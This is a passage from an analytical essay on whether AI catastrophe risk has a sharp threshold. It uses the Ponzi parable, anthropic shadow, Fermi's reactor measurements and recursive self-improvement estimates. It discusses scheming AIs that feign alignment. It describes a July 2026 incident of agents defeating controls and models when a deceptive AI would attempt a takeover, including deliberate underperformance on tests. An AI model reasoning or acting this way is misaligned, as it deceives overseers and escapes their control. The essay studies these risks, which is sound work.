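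The incident favors the essay on whether there is a sharp line between "before" and "after." These agents could defeat some human controls but could not take over the world, which puts them in the middle range the essay had described. People also noticed the attack and investigated it within weeks. Someone with the continuity view would expect a precursor like this. However, Yudkowsky and Soares never said that there would be no such incidents, and by their definition July 2026 was still "before," because the agents could not have killed everyone if they had tried.

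Whether fixes last would be a clearer test between the two views. If Barnett and his colleagues are right about iteration, developers should be able to fix this behavior, and the fix should still work in stronger agents with more freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the behavior to come back in forms that the developers had not trained against.

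## Arguments from a good record so far

AI agents broke into a company's systems in July 2026, but no AI has yet caused a catastrophe. People who doubt the threshold view often find that record reassuring. Yudkowsky thinks it is very weak evidence, and two years before the attack he explained why in a parable about a financial fraud.

### The Ponzi parable

A Ponzi scheme pays its early investors with money from later ones. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky (2024) imagines a spokesperson for such a scheme who tells an audience to ignore theories and look at the facts. The spokesperson argues that since everyone who invested with the firm's manager, Bernie Bankman, got back 144% of their money two years later, the next investors will too.

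A character called the Epistemologist replies that the spokesperson is relying on a theory too. People have seen past investors get their 144%, but they have not seen the next investors get it, or seen that past payouts lead to future ones. An honest manager who earned 20% a year would repay his early investors, but so would a fraud who hoped to attract more. The 144% figure also leaves out everyone who has not yet tried to withdraw their money.

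The payments are still some evidence that Bankman is honest. Suppose that a fraud of this kind has an even chance of surviving any two-year period and that an honest fund always pays. Each round of payments then favors honesty by 2 to 1, and five rounds favor it by 32 to 1. But if only one in a thousand people who offer a steady 20% a year is honest, Bankman is still about 97% likely to be a fraud. The Epistemologist has reason to start with such a low prior, because hardly anyone can earn 20% every year.

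The spokesperson also makes a version of the charge that doom theories are unfalsifiable. He asks whether the firm is certain to fail within two years, and the Epistemologist says that it might last longer. The spokesperson then boasts that his own forecast could be refuted in two years and his opponent's could not. The Epistemologist answers with the example of a coin. If one person thinks it is fair and another thinks it always lands heads, a single flip can refute only the second theory, but that is no reason to believe that coins found in the street always land heads. The Epistemologist is right, although the bolder theory does gain support each time the coin lands heads. One head favors it over the fair-coin theory by 2 to 1, and ten heads in a row favor it by 1,024 to 1.

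Yudkowsky accepts simple extrapolation in some cases. If physicists have measured the same electron mass for a century, the Epistemologist would predict the same value next year, because nobody knows of any smaller parts inside an electron or has any other relevant evidence. An investment firm is different because people know a great deal about what can go on inside one.

The parable then describes five stages of AI. In the first, AIs are too simple to think about wiping people out. In the second, they talk openly about foolish plans to do so, and their developers train them to stop. In the third, they have more coherent goals, but training can still remove some of those goals. In the fourth, they know what their developers want to see and show them that. In the fifth, they expect to win, so they act. An AI would look friendly in both the first stage and the fourth.

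### Objections to the parable

Many commenters accepted that a record supports a forecast only together with a theory of what produced it. Some of them thought the parable made this look harder than it is. They said an ordinary investor can reason that most people who offered such deals in the past were cheats, so Bankman probably is too. This argument also relies on past observations, and it rebuts the spokesperson without any philosophy. Another commenter answered that somebody still has to choose whether to compare Bankman with his own past or with other people who made similar offers. The reply was that common sense nearly always settles such choices.

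That seems right for investments. The Epistemologist's rule is to rely on a comparison class only if there is one defensible choice and the new case is as similar to the class's members as they are to each other. AI has several defensible comparison classes, including earlier AI models, other expensive technologies and the arrival of humans among less intelligent animals, and these lead to different forecasts. The choice is therefore hard for AI, but the parable can't show this because its example is easy.

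The parable also doesn't show that AI resembles a Ponzi scheme. One critic guessed that there are far more machine learning experts who doubt that AI will cause doom than there are economists who believe in Ponzi schemes. People have also seen many Ponzi schemes collapse, but nobody has seen an AI go through all five stages.

Other readers complained that Yudkowsky had picked a weak opponent. A later reviewer looked for people arguing that AI is safe simply because it has not killed anyone yet, and found none. Somebody suggested the essay by Barnett and his colleagues as an example, but the reviewer pointed out that it derives predictions from the "alien drives" theory and compares them with AIs' behavior, which the spokesperson would never do.

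A better argument from the record is based on how easily developers can steer current AIs. One commenter imagined a world in which training barely worked and AIs kept exploiting their developers' mistakes. People there should worry more about future AIs, so people in a world where training works fairly well should worry somewhat less. The argument is sound, but how much less they should worry depends on how similar training a weak AI is to training a strong one. The same commenter put the chance of scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims, at about 25%. He expected the evidence that arrives before any catastrophe to shift the odds by a factor of perhaps three in either direction.

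Investigators can also test a Ponzi scheme before it collapses. An auditor could observe the firm's true balance sheet, which one of the parable's characters lists among the things nobody can observe. If the firm takes in $100 million and invests none of it, after two years it owes $144 million and holds at most $100 million. New deposits don't close the gap, because they add as much to the firm's debts as to its cash. The audit would find the shortfall while the firm was still paying every investor who asked for money.

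Someone who suspects Bankman can therefore say in advance what an auditor will find. It is reasonable to ask for a similar prediction from people who expect AIs to hide their aims, just as physicists can measure the approach to some physical thresholds. But auditing an AI is harder, because accountants agree on how to count money, while researchers have no equally reliable way to identify an AI's aims, and developers may have trained away the most visible signs. The commenter who expected a threefold shift thought experiments could in principle settle whether an AI was scheming, though they might take a huge amount of work.

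### Repeated false alarms

A good record can also discredit the people who gave warnings. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the essayist Scott Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient wants to take an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. Alexander argues that a warning that something "might happen now" was not wrong just because it did not happen that time.

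Alexander had made the patient's mistake himself about President Biden. People said Biden had dementia in 2020 and again in 2022, and each time a good public performance seemed to prove them wrong. When they said it again in 2024, Alexander dismissed them. But he puts the chance that a man of Biden's age develops dementia at about 4% a year. That made it about 8% over the two years in which Alexander hadn't looked into the question, and the earlier false alarms did not reduce that risk.

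Alexander sees the same mistake in the argument over SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Opponents said safety advocates had worried about AIs trained with 10²³ FLOPs (arithmetic operations), then 10²⁴, and now 10²⁵. He compares the advocates to the doctor. He writes that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500, so the only question is when it becomes dangerous, and it is worth checking each time.

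The strongest objection is that this argument assumes the point in dispute. Alexander admits that it works only for risks that rise towards certainty. Every drug is toxic at some dose, but nothing guarantees that an elected party will eventually abolish elections. Someone who predicts this before every vote, like his character Penny Panic, should lose credibility each time she is wrong. AI will very probably become powerful enough to do serious harm, but the threshold view also requires a sudden jump in AI's effects. On the continuity view, AI could become extremely powerful without such a jump, so each larger AI that arrives without one should count a little against the threshold view.

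How much a good record should count depends on the probabilities behind the warnings. Alexander gives an example about arming Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking Russia into using a nuclear weapon; on the other, the chance is zero. Someone who starts at even odds should still give the first theory a 48.5% chance after three new types of weapon and no nuclear attack. But if Penny puts the chance of a dictatorship at 90% per election, three ordinary elections should destroy nearly all trust in her. A person who says only that the next AI "might be dangerous" could have meant 2% or 90%, so nobody can score the warning.

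### Ten possible steps to a threshold

A small calculation shows what both sides have right. A step in AI development might be a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Suppose there is an even chance that a danger threshold lies within the next ten steps, and that if it does, it is equally likely to be at each one.

There are then twenty equally likely cases. Ten have no threshold in this range, and each of the other ten has it at a different step from one to ten. The risk at the first step is one in twenty, or 5%. After six safe steps, fourteen cases remain. Four of these have a threshold, so the probability that it exists has fallen from 50% to 4/14, or about 29%. But one of the fourteen has the threshold at the next step, so the risk of that step has risen from 5% to 1/14, or about 7%.

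For any number *k* of safe steps from 0 to 9, the formulas are

P(threshold exists) = (10 − *k*) / (20 − *k*)

P(next step crosses it) = 1 / (20 − *k*)

People who find the record reassuring are right that a threshold is now less likely to exist. Six safe steps were certain if there was no threshold and had a 40% chance if there was one, so they favor its absence by 2.5 to 1. People who say the danger is nearer are also right, because the threshold, if it exists, is now 2.5 steps away on average, down from 5.5 at the start. The chance that the next step crosses it is the chance that it exists, which has fallen from 50% to 29%, multiplied by the chance that it comes next if it does exist, which has risen from 10% to 25%. The result has risen from 5% to about 7%.

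The two figures matter for different decisions. A company considering one more step faces a 7% risk, higher than the risk it accepted at the start. A government deciding whether to allow all the remaining steps faces a total risk of 29%, much lower than the 50% it faced at first.

These results depend on how the probability is spread over the steps. The table compares several assumptions before the first step and after six safe ones.

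| Assumption | Threshold exists: before | After six safe steps | Next step crosses it: before | After six safe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, all ten steps equally likely | 50% | 29% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| Even odds, later steps more likely* | 50% | 38% | 0.9% | 7.9% |
| Even odds, earlier steps more likely* | 50% | 15% | 9.1% | 6.2% |
| Even odds, then a constant 10% chance per step with no last step | 50% | 35% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
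| Certain threshold, all ten steps equally likely | 100% | 100% | 10% | 25% |

*The weights run from 1 to 10 in the first case and from 10 to 1 in the second.

The last row describes Alexander's drug, where some dose must be toxic and a good record shows only that the patient is closer to it. The row with a constant chance resembles Penny's elections, where each safe result makes the next one look safer. If someone is initially unsure whether the threshold exists, safe steps lower the probability that it does. They raise the risk of the next step only if the probability initially assigned to the threshold being at each later step does not fall too quickly.

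One commenter on the parable mentioned Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula that gives a more reassuring answer. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of failure and that all values of that chance are equally likely at first. After *n* successes in a row, the chance that the next trial fails is 1/(*n* + 2), so six successes reduce it from 50% to 12.5%. The rule suits repeated trials of the same kind. But each step in AI development produces an AI more powerful than any before it, and success with weaker ones may be poor evidence about the next. Much of the disagreement over the record is about whether these steps count as trials of the same kind.

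The calculation also assumes that people would notice if AI crossed the threshold, but in Yudkowsky's fourth stage they would not. If a crossing in the first six steps has a 50% chance of still looking safe, then after six apparently safe steps the chance that the threshold exists is 41%, not 29%. That includes an 18% chance that AI has already crossed it.

Critics of repeated warnings have a fair complaint about people who restart the count. After six safe steps, someone might still give even odds of a threshold in the *next* ten. Unless she has learned something new or had always expected the danger to extend that far, she has ignored evidence of 2.5 to 1 against her. People who give warnings can avoid this by publishing their full probability distribution before the first step.

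### Whether survivors can learn from survival

Some people would give the record no weight, because if AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to notice. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, develop this idea for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. They argue that historical records make such events look rarer than they are, because people can't find an event in their own past that would have prevented them from existing.

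In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens with probability *P* and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. Among the worlds that still have people in them, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

In one example from Ćirković and colleagues, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (*P* = 0.5) and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it (*Q* = 0.1). Out of a hundred such worlds, fifty have the catastrophe, and humanity survives in five of those and in the fifty without it. Survivors therefore find a catastrophe in five histories out of fifty-five, or about 9%, so the true chance is 5.5 times what they see. This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

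They use this to criticize a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. No one could have observed the Earth's destruction, so they think its survival isn't reassuring.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument for an anthropic shadow leaves out part of the evidence, because people are much more likely to survive if catastrophes are rare. He grants that once people know they have survived, the frequency of catastrophes in their history suggests a much higher true rate. But their survival is also evidence of a lower rate, and the two effects cancel. With a long enough record, the true rate is probably close to the observed one.

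Using the same figures, suppose one eruption has occurred in eleven generations, each eruption had a 10% chance of sparing humanity, and people are still alive. On one theory, eruptions happen in half of all generations, and on the other, in one of every eleven. Survival through all eleven generations favors the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Given survival, finding exactly one eruption favors the higher rate by about 4 to 1, the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, the two facts still favor the lower rate by about 72 to 1.

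Thomas also asks what an outsider would conclude. Jack lives on Earth, and Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Both know Earth's whole history. Jill would have existed even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. The only difference between what Jack and Jill know is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why this difference should give either of them evidence about volcanoes.

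People who think survival is uninformative often reason from the example of a fishing net. If the net has six-inch holes, the fisher can't learn from a catch of large fish whether the pond also has small ones. Thomas answers that this depends on why the net has those holes. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, Jack has to ask how likely it was that anyone would still be living on Earth, and that was more likely if eruptions were rare.

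Thomas's reply seems right about what the evidence supports, although part of it relies on a disputed view of how to reason when the number of people who ever live depends on the event in question. He expects some philosophers to reject that view. Ćirković and colleagues also wrote mainly about natural risks and thought that people could seldom learn much from ancient history about dangers they create themselves.

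The dispute changes the estimates in the ten-step example. Suppose that crossing the threshold would have killed everyone at once. If survival were no evidence about whether the threshold exists, the probability that it exists would still be 50% after six safe steps, and the risk from the next step would be 12.5%. On Thomas's reasoning, the probability is still 29% and the risk 7%, as calculated earlier.

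His model also suggests paying attention to accidents that people survive. If Jack has counted the eruptions and already knows how deadly they are, he learns nothing more about how often they occur from the fact that none was fatal. Likewise, researchers can count incidents like the one in July 2026 to estimate how often AI agents escape their controls. Humanity's survival is evidence about how likely such an incident is to be fatal, but surviving a few incidents doesn't show that the chance is small. If each one had a 10% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have a 59% chance of surviving five of them.

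## Thresholds that were measured before they were crossed

In the ten-step example, people could find a threshold only by taking a step and seeing what happened. But engineers have sometimes located a threshold before crossing it. The best-documented case is the point at which a pile of uranium can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, which Yudkowsky uses as a model for AI.

### Chicago Pile-1

In the autumn of 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues stacked graphite bricks and lumps of uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms unless they escape the pile or impurities absorb them first. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface. The multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, therefore rises as the pile grows, and the reaction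 sustains itself once *k* is above 1.

Even a pile below the threshold contains neutrons, because uranium emits a few spontaneously. Suppose this natural source adds *S* neutrons in each generation. The previous generation's *S* neutrons have left *kS* successors, the generation before that has left *k*²*S*, and so on. The total is

*S*(1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *S* / (1 − *k*)

The pile holds 10 times as many neutrons as the source supplies in a generation at *k* = 0.9, 100 times as many at 0.99, and 1,000 times as many at 0.999. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a training handbook, gives an example in which a source of 1,000 neutrons a second produces a level of 2,500 at *k* = 0.6 and 71,400 at *k* = 0.986.

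A count that approaches infinity is hard to extrapolate. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official report on the bomb project, the builders therefore used the inverse of the count, which falls to zero as *k* reaches 1. They also had to allow for the pile's size. If the material had a multiplication factor of exactly 1 in an infinitely large pile, the count at the center would grow with the square of the radius. So they divided the squared radius by the count, and any fall in the result meant the pile was getting closer to the threshold.

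The measurements below come from Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952). The last column gives the layer at which a straight line through each reading and the one above it reaches zero.

| Layers built | Count per minute | Squared radius ÷ count | Straight-line forecast of the critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 50 |
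| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi put the critical point at about layer 56, and his team stopped at layer 57. The earliest straight-line forecasts put the critical point eight layers too low, and later ones improved as the pile grew. These errors were safe because anyone who trusted the forecasts would have become careful earlier than necessary.

Extrapolating the trend in the counts would have given a much worse prediction. Between layers 15 and 45 the count grew by about 12% a layer, and the rate hardly changed from one stretch of ten layers to the next. Continuing that trend from layer 45 gives a count of about 3,900 at layer 54, where Fermi's team measured 12,400, and about 5,500 at layer 57, where the count grew without limit.

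This is partly what Yudkowsky means when he says he expects the same curves as everyone else. For thirty layers, a forecaster extrapolating the raw counts had no reason to expect a break. Fermi expected one because he had a theory of what produced the counts, and his team had already tested it on thirty smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction.

The theory also made predictions that could be proved wrong within days or hours. According to OSTI's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, the builders were working on layers 27 to 29 on 24 November. They finished the pile a week later, but a straight line through the readings at layers 15 and 29 already reaches zero near layer 49. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) reports that Fermi predicted the critical point days ahead "almost to the exact brick." On 2 December a colleague pulled the last control rod, which absorbs neutrons, out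 of the pile a little at a time. Fermi correctly predicted every movement of the instruments, once pointing to the place on the chart where the pen would level off. That afternoon he announced that the pen would keep climbing after the next pull, and it did.

Suppose that at layer 45, a threshold theorist had predicted a 50% chance of a count above 10,000 at layer 54, and a trend forecaster had predicted a 1% chance. The reading at layer 54 would favor the threshold theorist by 50 to 1, or more than five and a half bits of evidence. In the earlier invented example, ten unbroken periods of a trend provided only two and a half bits.

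Yudkowsky told Christiano that an almost-critical pile did exist before the first critical one, "one hour earlier." Little time separated the two piles, but anyone in the room with a neutron counter and the right theory could see the threshold coming for at least a week. A neighbor who judged the pile by its power would have seen nothing even after it went critical, because the team shut it down at about half a watt.

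The original design was less accurate than the forecasts made during construction. Smyth writes that the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height needed according to the most cautious estimates. Fermi thought the value of *k* from the earlier experiments was too low by 0.003 or 0.004. An error that small mattered near the threshold, and the team could correct it by measuring as they built.

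Growth after the crossing was also slow. With all the control rods out, *k* was about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled about once a minute. A small percentage of the neutrons from splitting atoms come out late, which slows the growth enough for people to control it by hand. With one control rod a centimeter from the critical position, the reaction took about four hours to respond. So passing a threshold does not by itself cause fast growth, because the speed also depends on how far past it the system goes and how long each generation lasts.

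People sometimes confuse this threshold with another nuclear discontinuity. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. That leap came from switching to a different energy source, with no comparable source in between. Yudkowsky's analogy is about what happens inside a single pile as people add to it. Grace concludes that the abrupt arrival of nuclear weapons should not make people much more confident that AI will arrive abruptly, which seems right.

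### Slower recovery before a collapse

Fermi's team had a theory that gave a numerical threshold, and a pile they could enlarge one layer at a time. Ecologists and climate scientists usually have neither, so they look for signs common to many systems approaching a tipping point.

Think of a lake that can be either clear or murky. When it is far from the threshold, a disturbance such as a storm soon wears off. As the lake loses stability, the forces that return it to normal weaken, so it recovers more slowly. Scientists call this critical slowing down. Suppose that a fraction *a* of any disturbance remains at the next reading, and that new random disturbances of variance *s*² keep arriving. The variance of the readings is then

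*s*² / (1 − *a*²)

The variance comes from the same kind of sum as the neutron count. It is 1.3 times the variance of the disturbances at *a* = 0.5, about 5 times at 0.9, and about 50 times at 0.99. The fraction *a* is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one reading and the next. Slower recovery, rising variance and rising autocorrelation are therefore the standard warning signs.

Researchers tested these signs on a real lake by gradually adding top predators over three years to upset its food web, and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports that the signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The experimenters knew they were pushing the lake toward a change, so the result shows that warnings can appear, but it is little evidence of how often they would appear in lakes that are in no danger.

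In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008) applied the idea to the distant past. The Earth's climate has often switched sharply from one fairly stable state to another, and they note how hard it is to prove that such a switch came from a tipping point. Such studies have to start with events that happened, which creates a statistical problem.

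In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that were not losing stability. A few collapsed anyway by chance, and the readings before those collapses showed the same patterns that precede a true tipping point. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the probability of the evidence given an explanation as the probability of the explanation given the evidence. Here, that means looking only at systems that collapsed, finding the warning signs in many of them, and concluding that the signs show a tipping point.

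Even fairly good warning signs can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 lakes are close to tipping, and that a test picks out 9 of those but also 20% of the healthy lakes. It will raise 207 alarms, of which 9 are correct. The likelihood ratio is 4.5 to 1, but a lake with an alarm still has only about a 4% chance of being close to tipping. In a second paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings argue that researchers should measure this trade-off between missed events and false alarms before relying on a warning. They found reliable warning difficult even in the best case they tested.

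The most prominent attempt to predict from such signs when a threshold will be crossed concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm surface water north and return cold water south at depth. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated from historical sea surface temperatures that it would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. Other climate scientists disputed the date, which depends on treating temperatures in one part of the ocean as a measure of the circulation and on assuming a particular mathematical form for the approach to collapse. The Ditlevsens published a range of dates, as critics ask threshold theorists to do, but the range is so wide that another decade without a collapse would be only weak evidence against their estimate.

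Some thresholds give no such warning. A large enough shock can push a system past its threshold before it has lost any stability. People can also push a system past its threshold between readings, and the system's slower response near the threshold makes this worse by delaying signs of its new state. Boettiger and Hastings cite earlier work that found sudden changes without warning signs in some classes of system, and they note that variance does not always rise near a tipping point. They also mention a kind of threshold where the system shows the warning sign of slowing down but does not suddenly collapse.

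A threshold that people can approach only once is harder still to locate in advance. *Just Before Collapse* (Kloor 2009) quotes a *Nature* paper which says that researchers may find thresholds in systems where they can watch the transition repeatedly, such as lakes and fields. Fermi had thirty smaller piles to measure first. If crossing a threshold in AI would be catastrophic, nobody can collect examples of crossings, and people will have to rely on measurements from below the threshold and a theory of what they mean.

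### A multiplication factor for AI research

Yudkowsky asked for such a theory long before his argument with Christiano. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he called the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability an AI gets when it applies its ability to improving AI. He treated its value as an open question.

Economists have since expressed part of this question as a parameter, *r*. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to train an AI to a given level. Roughly, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run when research effort doubles once. A common model is

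growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *R* is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *r* is λ/β.

Suppose that AI does all the research and doubling its efficiency doubles the research effort. Then *R* grows in step with *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI adds researchers, and progress slows down.

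Progress need not change abruptly when *r* crosses 1. With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.7% longer than the one before if *r* = 0.99, and 0.7% less time if *r* = 1.01. If the first doubling takes a year and *r* stays constant, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 145 years at *r* = 1.01, but in less than eight years at *r* = 1.2. No real system could follow the model that far. Still, anyone who expects a sudden takeoff from this loop needs to explain why *r* would be well above 1, or why each round of improvement would take AI very little time.

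In practice AI does only part of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies *r* by two other quantities: how much research effort rises with each extra point of AI capability, and how many points AI gains when its algorithms become more efficient. If the product is above 1, AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labor or computing power. This product is the closest thing available to *k*.

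The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which puts *r* at about 1. Multiplying efficiency by *e*, about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points to the score. For the product to exceed 1, each point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

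Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain, and conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but "appear to be strengthening."

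Their figures give a product of about 0.56. For the product to reach 1 over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research about twelve times as productive.

Earlier work agrees on one part of the question. Cunningham and colleagues report that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated from the history of software that progress is not self-sustaining if human effort stays fixed and nothing else is added to the feedback loop. Those estimates do not settle what happens once AI does much of the research, which is the case people are worried about.

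The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The lowest is 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest, and the highest is 10 times. They also cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times from AI. The table shows what their formula gives if research inputs triple each year and everything else stays the same. It leaves out the figure for small models.

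| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Product if AI doubled productivity | Product if AI quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The figures differ by a factor of five, and the highest is already past the threshold. That figure combines the fastest estimate of progress with a productivity estimate that is probably too high, so it is not a reason to think that AI has crossed the threshold. But measurements this imprecise are not enough to locate a threshold as closely as Fermi did. His early experiments were wrong about *k* by less than half a percent, and he could locate the threshold to within a few layers.

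The same equations do suggest a better way to watch for it. Below the threshold, feedback multiplies whatever growth the outside inputs would have produced. If the product is *x* and stays constant, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is

*r* × growth of outside inputs / (1 − *x*)

This has the same form as the neutron count. At *x* = 0.56 the feedback multiplies growth by about 2.3, at 0.9 by 10, and at 0.99 by 100. Someone who thinks AI is approaching this threshold should therefore expect growth in algorithmic efficiency to exceed growth in human labor and computing power by a widening margin. The inverse measure, growth in those inputs divided by growth in efficiency, should fall toward zero. If it stayed level for several years while AI took over more of the research, that would count against the theory.

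Near the threshold, the growth rate would take a long time to reach its new level, as it did in Fermi's pile, so the measurements would lag behind if *x* rose quickly. The companies also hold most of the data, so people who want to test this threshold theory have to ask them for it, whereas Fermi's team could take its own readings every night. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no data on how much companies spend running AI for research, and little reliable information on the computing power used to train models since 2024. They list what companies could publish without revealing much, such as how research spending divides among staff, experiments and running AI.

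OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on research decisions and found that its best model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Neither figure converts easily into percent per point, but both suggest that an average over 16 points understates the value of the latest point.

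The loop might also cross the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose training needs two processes of equal cost and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces that process's cost to nothing, the total cost falls only by half, and further progress depends on the other process. Computing power may be a similar limit if better algorithms help only in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for reasons like these. They think an acceleration limited to easily checked work, such as mathematics and software, is more likely in the near term than one across the whole economy.

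Unlike Fermi's pile, which stayed the same size when its builders stopped adding layers, AI progress can change the strength of its own feedback, because a more capable AI may be able to take over more of the research. A reading below 1 therefore doesn't mean that the loop will stay below 1 if people stop adding to it.

### Thresholds in motives

Christiano and Yudkowsky could in principle settle part of their dispute by measuring this loop, since it affects how fast AI can improve. But they also disagree about how an AI would behave, and the loop's speed doesn't show whether an AI is safe or planning anything. The product could be 0.5 or 1.5 whether or not the AI shared its developers' aims.

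Yudkowsky argues that an AI's incentives can change abruptly even if its abilities improve smoothly. His AI that waits until it can conceal everything is an example. Suppose that an AI would gain *G* from a successful takeover and lose *L* if people caught it. It should try only if its chance of success is above

*L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the loss from being caught is 19 times the gain from success, an AI that judges its chances correctly will make no attempts until its chance of success reaches 95%. A graph of its attempts would stay at zero up to that threshold, so neither the graph nor its inverse would help predict where the threshold is. Fermi, by contrast, could count neutrons below the threshold because they split atoms even before the pile could sustain a chain reaction.

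AIs that overestimate their chances would act too early, however. Suppose the true chance is 75%, and each AI's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About 2% of them, or 23 in a thousand, would then think their chances were above 95% and make an attempt. Most of those attempts would succeed, but a few would fail and give people something to investigate. With errors half as large, the expected number of attempts per thousand AIs is 0.03. The forecast also depends on the errors being independent, and a thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake, or none might.

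A person who expects a threshold of this kind can therefore make some near-term predictions, but only after saying how well AIs judge their own chances and how much their judgments differ. Researchers could also try to measure an AI's ability to succeed, for example by telling it to hide its actions and counting how often they catch it. But an AI with something to hide might do badly on purpose, which could distort the results in a way that was not possible with Fermi's counters.

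## AI 2027, a takeoff forecast with dated steps

Kokotajlo, whom Barnett had exempted from his charge against MIRI, later published a dated forecast of a rapid takeoff. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onward. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought claims about the future were often too vague, so they gave figures wherever they could.

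In AI 2027, AI gets better at coding through 2025 and 2026 and begins to speed up AI research. In early 2027 it can do nearly all the coding. It then takes over the rest of the research, and within about a year the fictional company OpenBrain has a superintelligence. AI 2027 has two endings. In the one it presents as more likely, AIs with goals of their own come to run companies and governments, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone.

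Kokotajlo and his colleagues call this progress continuous, and in their scenario weaker AI has large effects first. But they expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research, so their takeoff is fast by most people's standards. Their forecast shows that someone can expect a fast takeoff and still make predictions about what will happen before it. It doesn't show that Yudkowsky could do the same, because he expects less to happen beforehand.

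A story also differs from a set of probabilities. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained another difficulty in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event will leave it out every month, although it is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years. The authors therefore included details they thought improbable, and a wrong detail counts against them much less than a failed forecast made with 90% confidence would.

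### The predictions for 2025 and 2026

The table lists the main predictions and how they turned out, mostly as the authors later graded them. The middle column shows whether each prediction depends on the takeoff model or could have been made just as easily by someone who expected no takeoff.

| Prediction | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | Trend | 74.5% |
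| Leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | Trend | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | Trend | OpenAI was worth that in October |
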